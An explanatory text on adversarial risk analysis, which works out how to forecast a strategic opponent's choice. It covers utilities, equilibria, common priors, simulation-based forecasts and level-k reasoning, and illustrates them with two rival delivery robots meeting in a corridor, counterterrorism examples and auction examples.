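# Forecasting a strategic AI counterpart with adversarial risk analysis

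## The problem of predicting an opponent whose aims are not known

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for advising one party when its interests at least partly conflict with another's and it is unsure what the other side wants. The adviser treats the other side's choice as a decision problem, assigns probabilities to its possible aims and beliefs, and uses them to work out how likely each action is. Statisticians and decision analysts developed the method in the 2000s, mostly with terrorists and business rivals in mind, but it can also be applied to an AI agent that another firm has trained.

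Suppose two delivery robots with different owners meet head-on in a corridor one lane wide. Each can yield (back into a side bay) or push on, and must choose before it sees what the other does. The *analyst* is the party that receives the advice, here the first robot or the people who program it. The *counterpart* is the other robot. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to the analyst and then to the counterpart.

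| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Analyst pushes** | 1, −2 | −4, −4 |

A robot scores 1 if it gets through while the other makes way, −2 if it makes way for a robot that pushes, and −4 if the two collide. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. Robots already get in one another's way. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of them blocking a pavement. Those robots all belonged to one company, though, whereas nobody has authority over both robots in the corridor.

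### Choosing against a known probability

The figures in the table are *utilities*, numbers that measure how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. Each party has its own scale, so the two −4s do not mean that a collision harms both robots equally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that comparing one player's utilities with another's has no meaning in the standard theory.

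When the analyst does not know what the counterpart will do, it can weigh each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the *expected utility* of an action. The probability here is *subjective*: it measures the analyst's own degree of belief, and the analyst may hold one even about a robot it has never met. Let *q* be the analyst's probability that the counterpart pushes. Then

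- yielding has expected utility −2*q*;
- pushing has expected utility −4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 5*q*.

Pushing is better when 1 − 5*q* is greater than −2*q*, which means *q* is below 1/3. At *q* = 0.2, pushing has an expected utility of 0 and yielding has −0.4, so the analyst should push. At *q* = 0.5, the values are −1.5 and −1, so the analyst should yield. The *best response* to a belief about what the opponent will do is the action with the highest expected utility given that belief.

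The only difficulty is estimating *q*, and the estimate does not have to be very exact, because the analyst only needs to know whether *q* is above or below one third. A mistake matters little when *q* is near one third, but it matters more as *q* gets further away. Pushing against a robot that is certain to push gives a payoff 2 lower than yielding would have.

### Three equilibria and no way to choose

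The usual game-theoretic approach is to solve for both robots' choices at once. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both robots yielding is not an equilibrium, since either could switch to pushing and get 1 instead of 0. Both pushing, which causes a collision, is also not an equilibrium, since either could switch to yielding and get −2 instead of −4. It is an equilibrium for either robot to push while the other yields, because the one pushing would drop from 1 to 0 by yielding, and the one yielding would drop from −2 to −4 by pushing.

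Both robots randomise in the one remaining equilibrium, called the *mixed* equilibrium. If the counterpart pushes with probability exactly 1/3, the analyst expects −2/3 from either action and is therefore indifferent between them. By symmetry, the counterpart is indifferent when the analyst pushes with probability 1/3. The robots then collide one time in nine, both yield four times in nine, and one gets through in the remaining four. Each averages −2/3, which is worse than if both had yielded.

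The mixed equilibrium is an odd forecast because the counterpart's probability of pushing depends only on the *analyst's* payoffs. If the counterpart loses 3 instead of 4 in a collision, it still pushes with probability 1/3 in the new mixed equilibrium, although one would expect a robot with less to lose to push more often. The analyst's probability of pushing changes instead, from 1/3 to 1/2.

The definition does not single out one of these equilibria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article concedes that when there are several, the concept "loses much of its appeal", because some further process must lead the players to expect the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people often manage this through shared background. For example, a custom that whoever is leaving the building goes first would settle who gives way in the corridor. Two firms' robots may have no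 such custom in common. If each acts on the equilibrium that suits it best, both push ahead and collide. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list this problem among the standing objections to game theory as a guide to action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that AI agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same clear objective, though it expects better communication and reasoning to reduce such failures.

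### What the two sides would have to know about each other

An analyst reasoning toward an equilibrium soon has to consider beliefs about beliefs. The analyst should push if the analyst expects the counterpart to yield. The counterpart should yield if it expects the analyst to push, which depends on what it thinks the analyst expects, and so on. Game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

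Common knowledge of a fact is much stronger than each party knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Let *K*¹(*A*) stand for "everyone knows *A*", *K*²(*A*) for "everyone knows *K*¹(*A*)", and so on. *A* is common knowledge when all of these hold. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in 1969.

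Even common knowledge of the payoff table, and of the fact that both robots maximise expected utility, would not determine what either robot does in the corridor. It is still reasonable for a robot to push if it expects the other to yield, and to yield if it expects the other to push. Each expectation can be justified in the same way, by what the other robot expects. To single out one equilibrium, the robots would also need common knowledge that they intend to follow it.

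The payoffs are seldom common knowledge. In 1967, John Harsanyi addressed this by giving each player a *type*, private information that fixes the player's utilities and probabilities. The players do not know each other's types, but they share a *common prior*, a commonly known probability distribution over the types. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the types as though they "had been jointly drawn at random from populations with commonly-known ...". In a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, each player has a rule that specifies what each of their types does, and no type would gain by departing from its rule while the other players keep to theirs.

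A small change to the corridor example shows how much the prediction depends on the common prior. Suppose some robots of the counterpart's model have heavy bumpers, so they lose only 1 in a collision. A robot with bumpers does better by pushing, whatever the analyst does. If 40% of the robots have bumpers, and this is common knowledge, the probability that the counterpart pushes is at least 0.4. That is above one third, so the analyst yields. The ordinary robots can work this out, so they push as well, and the game has a single equilibrium. If only 10% have bumpers, the ambiguity returns, with one equilibrium in which the analyst pushes and the ordinary robots yield, and another in which the analyst yields and all the robots push.

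Now suppose the analyst believes 40%, but the counterpart's programmers think the analyst believes 10%. An ordinary counterpart might well back off because it expects the analyst to push, and the analyst backs off too. Neither side has reasoned incorrectly, but the equilibrium calculation assumed a shared starting point that they didn't have.

An analyst facing another firm's trained agent lacks nearly all of this. The analyst knows their own utilities and can usually list the actions open to both sides, but does not know the counterpart's type and has no common prior from which to infer it. To have a common prior, the two firms would in effect have to tell each other what they believe, which rivals have good reason not to do. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks make this point about auctions in *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, where a common prior would require bidders to disclose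 their true beliefs about what the item is worth to the others. Theorists have proposed versions of Bayesian game theory without a common prior, but according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019) these "have not caught on".

### Treating the opponent like the weather

Conventional risk analysis avoids the problem of shared knowledge because it serves one decision maker and doesn't require anyone else's beliefs. An engineer who assesses a reactor or a flood defence draws an event tree, a branching diagram of what may happen, and puts a probability on each branch. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, in the statistics magazine Chance, classical game theory assumes that the opponent is Mr. Spock, while classical risk analysis assumes that the opponent is Nature.

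In the corridor, suppose the analyst keeps a log of past meetings, and the counterpart pushed in half of them. With *q* = 0.5, the best response is to yield, at an expected utility of −1, so the analyst decides to always yield. That policy would have no effect on how often a storm arrives, but a counterpart that notices it will push every time, because pushing now carries no risk, and the analyst will get −2 at each meeting. The log was accurate, but the analyst could no longer rely on it after acting on it, because the counterpart changed its behavior in response.

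The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the same distinction with the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. If one bridge is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks and one has cobras on it, the traveller can estimate the dangers by watching for a while. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, any reason for the traveller to choose a particular bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait at that bridge.

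Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use this to argue against having experts rank attacks by likelihood. In their example, a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, where the defender may be prepared, and the bottom two, which may be too hard to carry out, and picks the middle one. The attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero, whatever ranking the experts produce. If the attacker instead tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even one from a random number generator.

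Keeping the analysis secret does not fix this. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. Based on those odds, the attacker should choose B, so a conventional analysis puts the whole budget into guarding against B. The odds are correct, but suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. It then chooses B 60% of the time and A otherwise. Guarding against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

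The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk modelled terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* found this inadequate and recommended that the department also explore models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries who pursue their own objectives.

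### Advice for one side

The alternative to both approaches is to advise a single client, as risk analysis does, while still taking the opponent's reasoning into account. This idea goes back to 1982, when the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed an asymmetric treatment of conflict. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, summarise his proposal as prescriptive advice to one party, conditional on a probabilistic description of how the others will behave. In the same year, Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what follows for game theory if a player assigns subjective probabilities to an opponent's actions, as to any other unknown. Harsanyi (1982) disputed their proposal in *Comment---Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Neither Raiffa nor Kadane and Larkey supplied a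 procedure for arriving at the probabilities.

The demand for a way to predict such an opponent came from counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a 2008 talk, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, the statistician David Banks, who sat on the National Academies panel, described an early exercise that compared four defences against a smallpox attack, from stockpiling vaccine to inoculating nearly everyone. The costs were uncertain, so Banks and colleagues simulated the table of costs 100 times and recorded the best defence under two rules. Under minimax, which guards against the worst the opponent could do, mass inoculation was best in 39 runs and stockpiling in only 13. When they
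 instead minimised expected loss, assuming a 1% chance of a major attack if the government only stockpiled, stockpiling was best in 99.

The 1% was a guess, made without help from any intelligence analyst, and the result depended heavily on it. When the exercise used 10% instead and raised the other attack probabilities too, stockpiling won only 15 runs and inoculating first responders won 40. Expected utility gives sensible advice if the forecast of the opponent is sensible, but that forecast was the least supported part of the analysis.

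Rios Insua, Rios and Banks set out a general framework for filling that gap in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The framework extends standard risk analysis tools, such as influence diagrams (graphs that link decisions, uncertain events and payoffs), to problems with an intelligent opponent. The analyst models the opponent's decision, states what is unknown about the opponent's utilities and beliefs, and turns that uncertainty into probabilities for the opponent's actions. Banks, Rios and Insua followed it with a book, *Adversarial risk analysis* (2015), which won the International Society for Bayesian Analysis's De Groot Prize in 2017.

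Adversarial risk analysis was designed for human opponents, whose motives an expert on terrorism or on a rival company could at least discuss. The counterpart in the corridor is a *learned agent*, which means its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Even its makers may therefore be unable to write down the payoffs it acts on, and it may keep changing as it meets the analyst again. The question is how well adversarial risk analysis can anticipate such an agent when it meets a rival in a shared environment, and whether the forecast is a better basis for action than an equilibrium.

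## How adversarial risk analysis builds a forecast of the opponent's choice

The analyst forecasts an opponent's choice by solving the opponent's decision problem many times, each time with a different guess about the opponent's goals and beliefs. The analyst's probability that the opponent will take an action is the share of guesses under which that action is best for the opponent. In the corridor, this procedure gives *q*, the probability that the counterpart pushes.

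### Writing down two decision problems

Let *d* be the analyst's action, *a* the counterpart's action and *s* the outcome. The analyst needs a utility *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*) for each combination and a probability *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*) for each outcome, given what both sides do. The analyst also needs π(*a*), the *forecast distribution*, which gives a probability for each action open to the counterpart. If the two sides move simultaneously, the expected utility of *d* is

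EU(*d*) = Σ *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*) *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*) π(*a*),

summed over every *a* and *s*, and the analyst picks the *d* with the highest total. Banks and colleagues consider π(*a*) the hardest of these quantities to obtain, since conventional risk analysis can supply the outcome probabilities and the utilities are the client's own.

To get π(*a*), the analyst writes down the same problem from the other side. The counterpart has its own utility *v*(*d*, *a*, *s*), its own outcome probabilities *g*(*s* | *d*, *a*) and a belief *r*(*d*) about what the analyst will do. If it maximises expected utility, it chooses the *a* with the highest value of

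EU(*a*) = Σ *v*(*d*, *a*, *s*) *g*(*s* | *d*, *a*) *r*(*d*),

summed this time over *d* and *s*. An analyst who knew *v*, *g* and *r* could predict the choice with certainty, ties aside.

Practitioners often draw the problem before they put numbers on it. A *bi-agent influence diagram* has a square for each decision, a circle for each uncertain event and a hexagon for each party's utility. Banks and colleagues use white shapes for what concerns only the defender, grey for only the attacker, and striped for both. An arrow into a square shows what the party knows when it makes that decision, and an arrow into a circle or a hexagon shows an influence. The diagram for the corridor has two squares, a striped circle for whether the robots collide, and two hexagons. No arrow joins the squares, because neither robot sees the other's choice before making its own.

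The analyst then splits this drawing into two ordinary influence diagrams, one per party. In each diagram, the other party's square becomes a circle, because each party can only assign probabilities to the other's choice. *Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and Cano, 2019) extends the method to longer sequences of decisions, some of them simultaneous or repeated.

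### Drawing samples and counting

The analyst does not know *v*, *g* and *r*, but can put a joint probability distribution *F* on them. The counterpart's utility function, treated in this way as an unknown quantity with a distribution, is called a *random utility*. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw one utility function, one set of outcome probabilities and one belief about the analyst from *F*.
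2. Find the counterpart's best action for that draw.
3. Repeat this *K* times and set π(*a*) to the number of draws in which *a* was best, divided by *K*.
4. Put π(*a*) into the analyst's own formula and choose the best *d*.

The probabilities in the forecast come entirely from the analyst's ignorance, because in each draw the counterpart does what is best for it. Paté-Cornell and Guikema had earlier proposed using single best guesses for the attacker's inputs and making the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility. Rios and colleagues object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would choose the best attack every time, not just more often than the others.

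Suppose the analyst in the corridor is sure of the counterpart's payoffs except for its loss from a collision, *X*, which was 4 in the original table. Let *r* now be the counterpart's probability that the analyst pushes. The counterpart's expected utilities have the same form as the analyst's, with −2*r* for yielding and (1 − *r*) − *Xr* for pushing. The counterpart therefore does better by pushing when *r* < 1/(*X* − 1), for any *X* above 1. When *X* is 4, this gives the same one-third threshold as before. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) derives a forecast of the same form, the probability that one uncertain quantity is smaller than another, for an adversary who must decide whether to act at all.

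Suppose the analyst thinks *X* could be anything from 2 to 6 and *r* anything from 0 to 1, with all values in each range equally likely and the two independent. Five draws might look like this.

| *X* | *r* | 1/(*X* − 1) | Counterpart's best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | Push |
| 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Yield |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Push |
| 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | Yield |
| 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.33 | Yield |

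The counterpart pushes in two of the five draws, so this tiny sample gives *q* = 0.4. The example is simple enough to solve exactly. For a given *X*, the chance that *r* falls below the threshold is 1/(*X* − 1), and averaging this over *X* from 2 to 6 gives ln(5)/4, or about 0.40. Yielding then has an expected utility of −0.80 and pushing has −1.01, so the analyst should yield.

Replacing the two distributions with their averages would mislead the analyst. At those averages, *X* = 4 and *r* = 0.5, the counterpart is certain to yield, so the analyst would conclude that pushing is safe. But the averages leave out the robots that push, which are those that lose little in a collision or expect the analyst to give way.

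### What the counterpart expects of the analyst

Now keep the same distribution for *X* and change only the range of *r*.

| Range of *r* | Forecast *q* | Analyst's utility from yielding | Analyst's utility from pushing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −1.01 | Yield |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.71 | −1.42 | −2.54 | Yield |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.52 | Push |

If *r* is at most 0.5, every counterpart with *X* below 3 pushes, and many of the others do too. If *r* is at least 0.5, every counterpart with *X* above 3 yields. The forecast rises or falls by a factor of seven even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the counterpart's payoffs. Here the forecast depends on what the analyst thinks the counterpart believes about the analyst.

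The collision cost also matters. If *X* could be as high as 10, with *r* again anywhere from 0 to 1, *q* falls to 0.27 and the analyst should push. The analyst can learn something about *X* by looking at the other robot's bumpers or pricing its repairs, but finding out what a robot expects of a stranger is much harder.

One way to estimate *r* is to repeat the procedure from the counterpart's point of view. Suppose the counterpart is unsure of the analyst's collision cost and forecast, and uses the same ranges for them, 2 to 6 and 0 to 1. It would then calculate that the analyst pushes with probability 0.40. If the analyst uses this value for *r*, the counterpart pushes whenever *X* is below about 3.5, which gives *q* = 0.37. The analyst should still yield, but the two options are now only about 0.11 apart.

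Each further round adds a layer to "I think that it thinks", much as in *level-k reasoning*, where level 0 ignores the opponent and each higher level best-responds to the level below. Rios and colleagues advise adding layers only while the analyst has information to put into the next one. When that information runs out, the analyst assigns a distribution directly, or a non-informative one, such as a uniform distribution, if there is nothing to base it on. They also require a sensitivity test of that last distribution before anyone relies on the result. The uniform distribution for *r* in the corridor fails this test because the advice reverses when *r* is in the upper half of its range.

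A worked example by Rios and colleagues has more layers. The US Department of Homeland Security must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing whether marshals are on board. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 with marshals and 0.8 without. With marshals, the department's utility is 80 if no hijacking succeeds and 0 if one does. Without marshals, these utilities are 100 and 10.

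The department believes there is an 80% chance that it faces a Class I attacker, who can think through the department's problem, so it simulates how that attacker would simulate the department's choice. In each draw, it samples the attacker's guesses at the department's utilities and probabilities, including how likely the department thinks an attack is. It draws that last guess from a uniform distribution because it knows nothing about it. The share of draws in which marshals are the department's best choice becomes the centre of a distribution for the probability that the attacker assigns to marshals. The department then draws from that distribution, and from those for the attacker's own utilities and probabilities, to see how often an attack is the attacker's best choice.

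The department assigns the other 20% of the probability to a Class II attacker. It does not know how this attacker reasons, so it directly assumes that he puts the chance of marshals at around 75%.

With 10,000 draws for each class, the estimated probability of a hijacking attempt is 0.84 for a Class I attacker and 0.39 for a Class II attacker. The weighted forecast is 0.75, which gives the department an expected utility of 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. The advice to use marshals depends much less on the exact forecast than the advice in the corridor case did. With these payoffs, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above 0.31, so the department should use them even if it is certain to face a Class II attacker.

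### When the counterpart sees the analyst's move

If the analyst moves first and the counterpart watches, the counterpart no longer needs a belief about the analyst's action, so *r* drops out. The analyst instead needs a separate forecast for each action of their own, π(*a* | *d*), the probability that *a* is the counterpart's best reply to *d*. With *V* and *G* for the uncertain versions of *v* and *g*,

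π(*a* | *d*) = Pr( *a* maximises Σ *V*(*d*, *a*, *s*) *G*(*s* | *d*, *a*) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *s*. The analyst's expected utility is the same as before except that π(*a* | *d*) replaces π(*a*):

EU(*d*) = Σ *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*) *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*) π(*a* | *d*).

In the influence diagram, an arrow now runs from the analyst's square to the counterpart's.

Suppose the analyst's robot enters the lane first, in plain view, and can't back out. A counterpart with *X* between 2 and 6 would never choose to collide with it, since the counterpart loses only 2 by making way. Let *X* range from 0 to 6 instead, to include robots with heavy bumpers that lose less in a collision. If the analyst pushes, the counterpart pushes only when *X* is below 2, which has probability 1/3. The analyst's expected utility is then (1/3)(−4) + (2/3)(1), or −0.67. If the analyst yields, every counterpart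 takes the lane, because 1 is better than 0, and the analyst gets −2, so the analyst should push.

The analyst's best choice depends on the order of moves. If the same robots choose simultaneously, with *r* anywhere from 0 to 1, then *q* is 0.60 and the analyst should yield, because yielding yields −1.20 and pushing −2.01. Going first helps the analyst only because the counterpart can see that the analyst is committed.

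*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how uncertainty about the attacker can change the advice. An organisation picks one of ten security protocols, numbered 0 to 9, and a hacker who sees the choice decides whether to attack. A successful attack costs the organisation €7 million. Level 8 costs €0.45 million and lets 5% of attacks through, while level 9 costs €0.50 million and lets 1% through. If the organisation knew that the hacker's appetite for risk was exactly 1 on the paper's scale, which is the best estimate, level 8 would be enough to deter an attack and would be the best choice.

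Ekin and colleagues then let the hacker's appetite for risk range uniformly from 0 to 2 and make the hacker's estimate of success uncertain too. The best choice becomes level 9. On their figures, at the average success rate, a hacker with an appetite above roughly 1.15 (about two-fifths of the range) would still attack level 8. At the same rate, level 9 deters even a hacker at the top of the range, for another €50,000. In games with this simple sequence of moves, the procedure gives the same answer as a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, though it starts from different assumptions.

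The forecast can also change abruptly from one defence to the next. In a larger case from Ekin and colleagues, a firm buys protection against a competitor who may flood its website with traffic for up to 30 days. With no protection, the forecast is a full 30-day attack, and a plan rated at 5 gigabits per second hardly changes the forecast. At 10 gigabits, the forecast splits between long and short attacks because small changes in the assumptions about the attacker lead to very different best replies. At 15 gigabits, the forecast is no attack. Larger plans only add cost, so the firm should buy the 15-gigabit plan.

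When the first mover has private information, it again has to form beliefs about the opponent's beliefs. Rios and colleagues consider a defender who knows which sites are vulnerable and an attacker who sees only which ones the defender protects. The attacker can use Bayes' rule to infer that a heavily guarded site may be especially vulnerable. To predict that inference, the defender has to estimate what the attacker thinks a defender would do under each possible pattern of vulnerability. The same difficulty arises when the defender can act again after the attack, because the attacker's choice then depends on the response it expects. A robot that enters the lane first but can still reverse out faces this difficulty.

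### Three kinds of uncertainty

Adversarial risk analysis separates three kinds of uncertainty the analyst may have, which Banks and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have acted. For example, the −4 in the corridor table for two robots that both push could be an average over an 80% chance of a collision worth −5 and a 20% chance of a harmless stop worth 0. Conventional risk analysis handles this kind of uncertainty through *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*).

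*Epistemic* uncertainty is about the inputs to the opponent's decision: utilities, probabilities and resources. These include *X* and *r*, which the distribution *F* describes. *Concept* uncertainty is about how the opponent turns those inputs into a decision. An opponent may maximise expected utility, look for an equilibrium, follow a habit or choose at random. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) covers opponents with such different kinds of rationality.

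Banks and colleagues illustrate all three kinds of uncertainty with a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A bidder who couldn't inspect the book doesn't know whether it is torn or has notes by John Nash in the margins, which is aleatory uncertainty. The bidder has epistemic uncertainty about how much the book is worth to the rival and how much money the rival has. The bidder also has conceptual uncertainty about whether the rival works out an equilibrium bid or just offers some fraction of what the book is worth to him.

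The analyst deals with concept uncertainty by assigning a probability to each way the counterpart might decide, then averaging the forecasts weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the counterpart maximises expected utility, with *X* from 2 to 6 and *r* from 0 to 1 as in the first forecast, and a 30% chance that it is programmed to yield to anything in its path. The forecast probability that it pushes is then 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.28. The analyst should now push, because pushing has an expected utility of −0.41, compared with −0.56 for yielding. The 30% chance that the counterpart does not calculate is enough to change the advice from yielding to pushing.

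Repeated encounters give the analyst evidence about how the opponent decides. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a traveller who moves through a network, such as a convoy commander in a city during an insurgency. She incurs a cost for each road and collects a payoff at each new junction. Before each move, an opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%. A Type 0 opponent cuts the payoff at the most valuable junction. A Type 1 opponent expects her to avoid that junction, so it usually cuts the payoff at the second most valuable one.

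The traveller uses a beta distribution to represent her uncertainty about the probability that her opponent is Type 0. In the simulations, all values of this probability are equally likely at the start. After each move, she compares the payoff she received with the payoff she expected and calculates a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures how well the result fits a Type 0 opponent. She adds γ to the evidence for Type 0 and 1 − γ to the evidence for Type 1, so an ambiguous observation counts partly for each.

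A low payoff might mean that the opponent interfered or that the junction was never worth much, so a traveller with a poor model of the payoffs learns slowly about her opponent. The different kinds of uncertainty are therefore easier to separate in a model than to tell apart from observations. An analyst in the corridor who sees the counterpart push cannot tell from that alone whether it loses little in a collision, expected the analyst to yield, or always pushes.

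### The cost of computing the forecast

The corridor needs no simulation, and 10,000 draws would usually get within 0.01 of the exact forecast anyway. Larger problems become expensive because the analyst must solve an entire optimisation problem for every draw, and in sequential games must do so again for every action the analyst might take. Ekin and colleagues count the random samples that the direct method needs in a sequential game as

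|*D*| × [*J* × (|*A*| × *Q* + 2) + 2*P*].

Here |*D*| and |*A*| are the numbers of actions open to the analyst and the opponent, and *J* is the number of draws of the opponent's utilities and probabilities. *Q* and *P* are the numbers of samples used to estimate each expected utility of the opponent and the analyst, respectively. With 100 actions on each side and *J*, *Q* and *P* all equal to 1,000, the total is about 10 billion.

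*Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) shows how quickly the amount of computation grows. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields in steps of 10%, and the second sees the first one's choice. Each has 11 possible strategies with two battlefields and 1,001 with five. More battlefields also add unknown utilities and uncertain outcomes, so the number of computations rises from just over 1 million to 10 quadrillion.

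El-Amine reduces the computation by sampling strategies unevenly. The program tries every strategy a few times, then gives most of the remaining samples to those that look close to the best. It does the same within the opponent's problem. With five battlefields, this cut the running time from 43 days to 44 hours, even though the comparison method already used algebraic shortcuts that happen to work in this example. With three battlefields, the new method was slower, taking 24 minutes against 9. In 102 runs with four battlefields, it found the true best strategy every time.

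Ekin and colleagues adapt *augmented probability simulation* to games. The computer treats the analyst's own decision as random and samples decisions and outcomes together, in proportion to utility times probability, so it doesn't need to loop through the actions. It therefore samples each decision in proportion to its expected utility, and the decision it samples most often is the best one. All utilities must be positive, which the analyst can ensure by adding a constant.

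In the first corridor forecast, adding 5 to every utility makes the expected utilities 4.20 for yielding and 3.99 for pushing. The sampler would then draw yielding only about 51% of the time, and it would take a long run to be sure that yielding was drawn more often than pushing. Raising the expected utilities to a power widens this gap. The sampler does this by drawing several outcomes for each decision and multiplying their utilities together. With a power of 50, it would draw yielding about 93% of the time.

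Ekin and colleagues compared the two methods on a game in which each side commits some fraction of its resources and the attacker's payoffs are known. Finding the best fraction to the nearest 0.1 took 0.007 seconds with direct simulation and 0.240 seconds with the augmented method. To the nearest 0.01, direct simulation took 13.5 seconds and the augmented method took 2.5. At a precision of 0.001, direct simulation did not reach a stable answer even with 10 million samples. The augmented method is therefore useful when there are many actions or a continuous range of them, but direct simulation is enough for a choice between yielding and pushing.

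*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) instead uses gradients to solve sequential games with continuous decisions in many dimensions. The method repeatedly adjusts the first mover's decision in the direction that improves its payoff, accounting for how the opponent's best reply will change. It scales well, but according to Ekin and colleagues it works only when the expected utilities have a formula. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) extended augmented simulation from simple sequential games to general two-agent influence diagrams, including those with continuous decisions.

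## Models of how the opponent reasons

The forecasts in the corridor changed most when the analyst changed *r*, the counterpart's probability that the analyst pushes. Models of the opponent's reasoning differ mainly in how the opponent arrives at this probability. An opponent may ignore the analyst altogether, reason a fixed number of steps ahead, look for an equilibrium, or model the analyst in the same way that the analyst models it. It may also choose by some rule other than maximising expected utility.

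### Opponents who ignore the analyst

A *non-strategic* opponent follows a rule that doesn't depend on what it expects the analyst to do. A delivery robot might always yield, for example, or push whenever it is running late. The analyst needs no theory of such an opponent's beliefs, only a forecast based on past behaviour or expert opinion. In their overview, Banks and colleagues combine the two with a simple formula. The analyst gives each action a starting count α that reflects prior opinion, and adds *x*, the number of times the opponent has taken that action:

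π(*a*ᵢ) = (αᵢ + *x*ᵢ) / Σ (αⱼ + *x*ⱼ).

Suppose both starting counts are 1 and the counterpart pushed in three of eight past meetings. The forecast probability of a push is then (1 + 3)/(2 + 8), or 0.4, so the analyst should yield. With larger starting counts, each meeting would change the forecast less.

In *fictitious play*, a similar procedure from game theory, every player repeatedly chooses the best response to the others' past choices. Under some conditions this leads the players to a Nash equilibrium, but that is not guaranteed when only the analyst uses the formula and the two sides meet only a handful of times. The forecast also fails if the counterpart is tracking the analyst's past choices, as with the robot that learns to push against an analyst who always yields.

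If there is no record of the action, the analyst can break the forecast into easier guesses. *Auctions* (2015), a chapter of the book by Banks, Rios and Rios Insua, gives the example of Bonnie, who makes a sealed bid for a rare book worth $150 to her. She thinks the book could be worth anything from $0 to $200 to Clyde, her only rival, and that he will bid some fraction of that value, 90% on average, without considering what she might do. These guesses give her a distribution for his bid, and her best bid is then about $75.

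### Reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead

In one level-k model of the corridor, a level-0 robot pushes half the time, and a robot at each higher level best-responds to the level below. With the original payoffs, the best response is to push only if the other robot's chance of pushing is below one third.

| Level | Chance it gives to the other robot pushing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None considered | Pushes half the time |
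| 1 | 0.5 | Yields |
| 2 | 0 | Pushes |
| 3 | 1 | Yields |

The pattern continues, with odd levels yielding and even levels pushing. An analyst who misjudges the counterpart's level by one therefore predicts the opposite move, unless one of the two levels is 0. If the analyst mistakes level 1 for level 2, they yield to a robot that was going to yield, and their payoff is 0 instead of 1. If they mistake level 2 for level 1, they push and collide with the robot, and their payoff is −4 instead of −2. An error of two levels does no harm here, because levels 1 and 3 both yield.

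The forecast also depends on how level 0 behaves, which the analyst has to invent. If a level-0 robot pushes only 20% of the time, level 1 pushes, level 2 yields, and every later row of the table reverses, even though the higher levels reason the same way as before.

*Auctions* advises the analyst to think exactly one level higher than the opponent, because anyone who goes further is solving the wrong problem. Banks and colleagues report that human opponents rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, put the usual limit at level 2 or 3.

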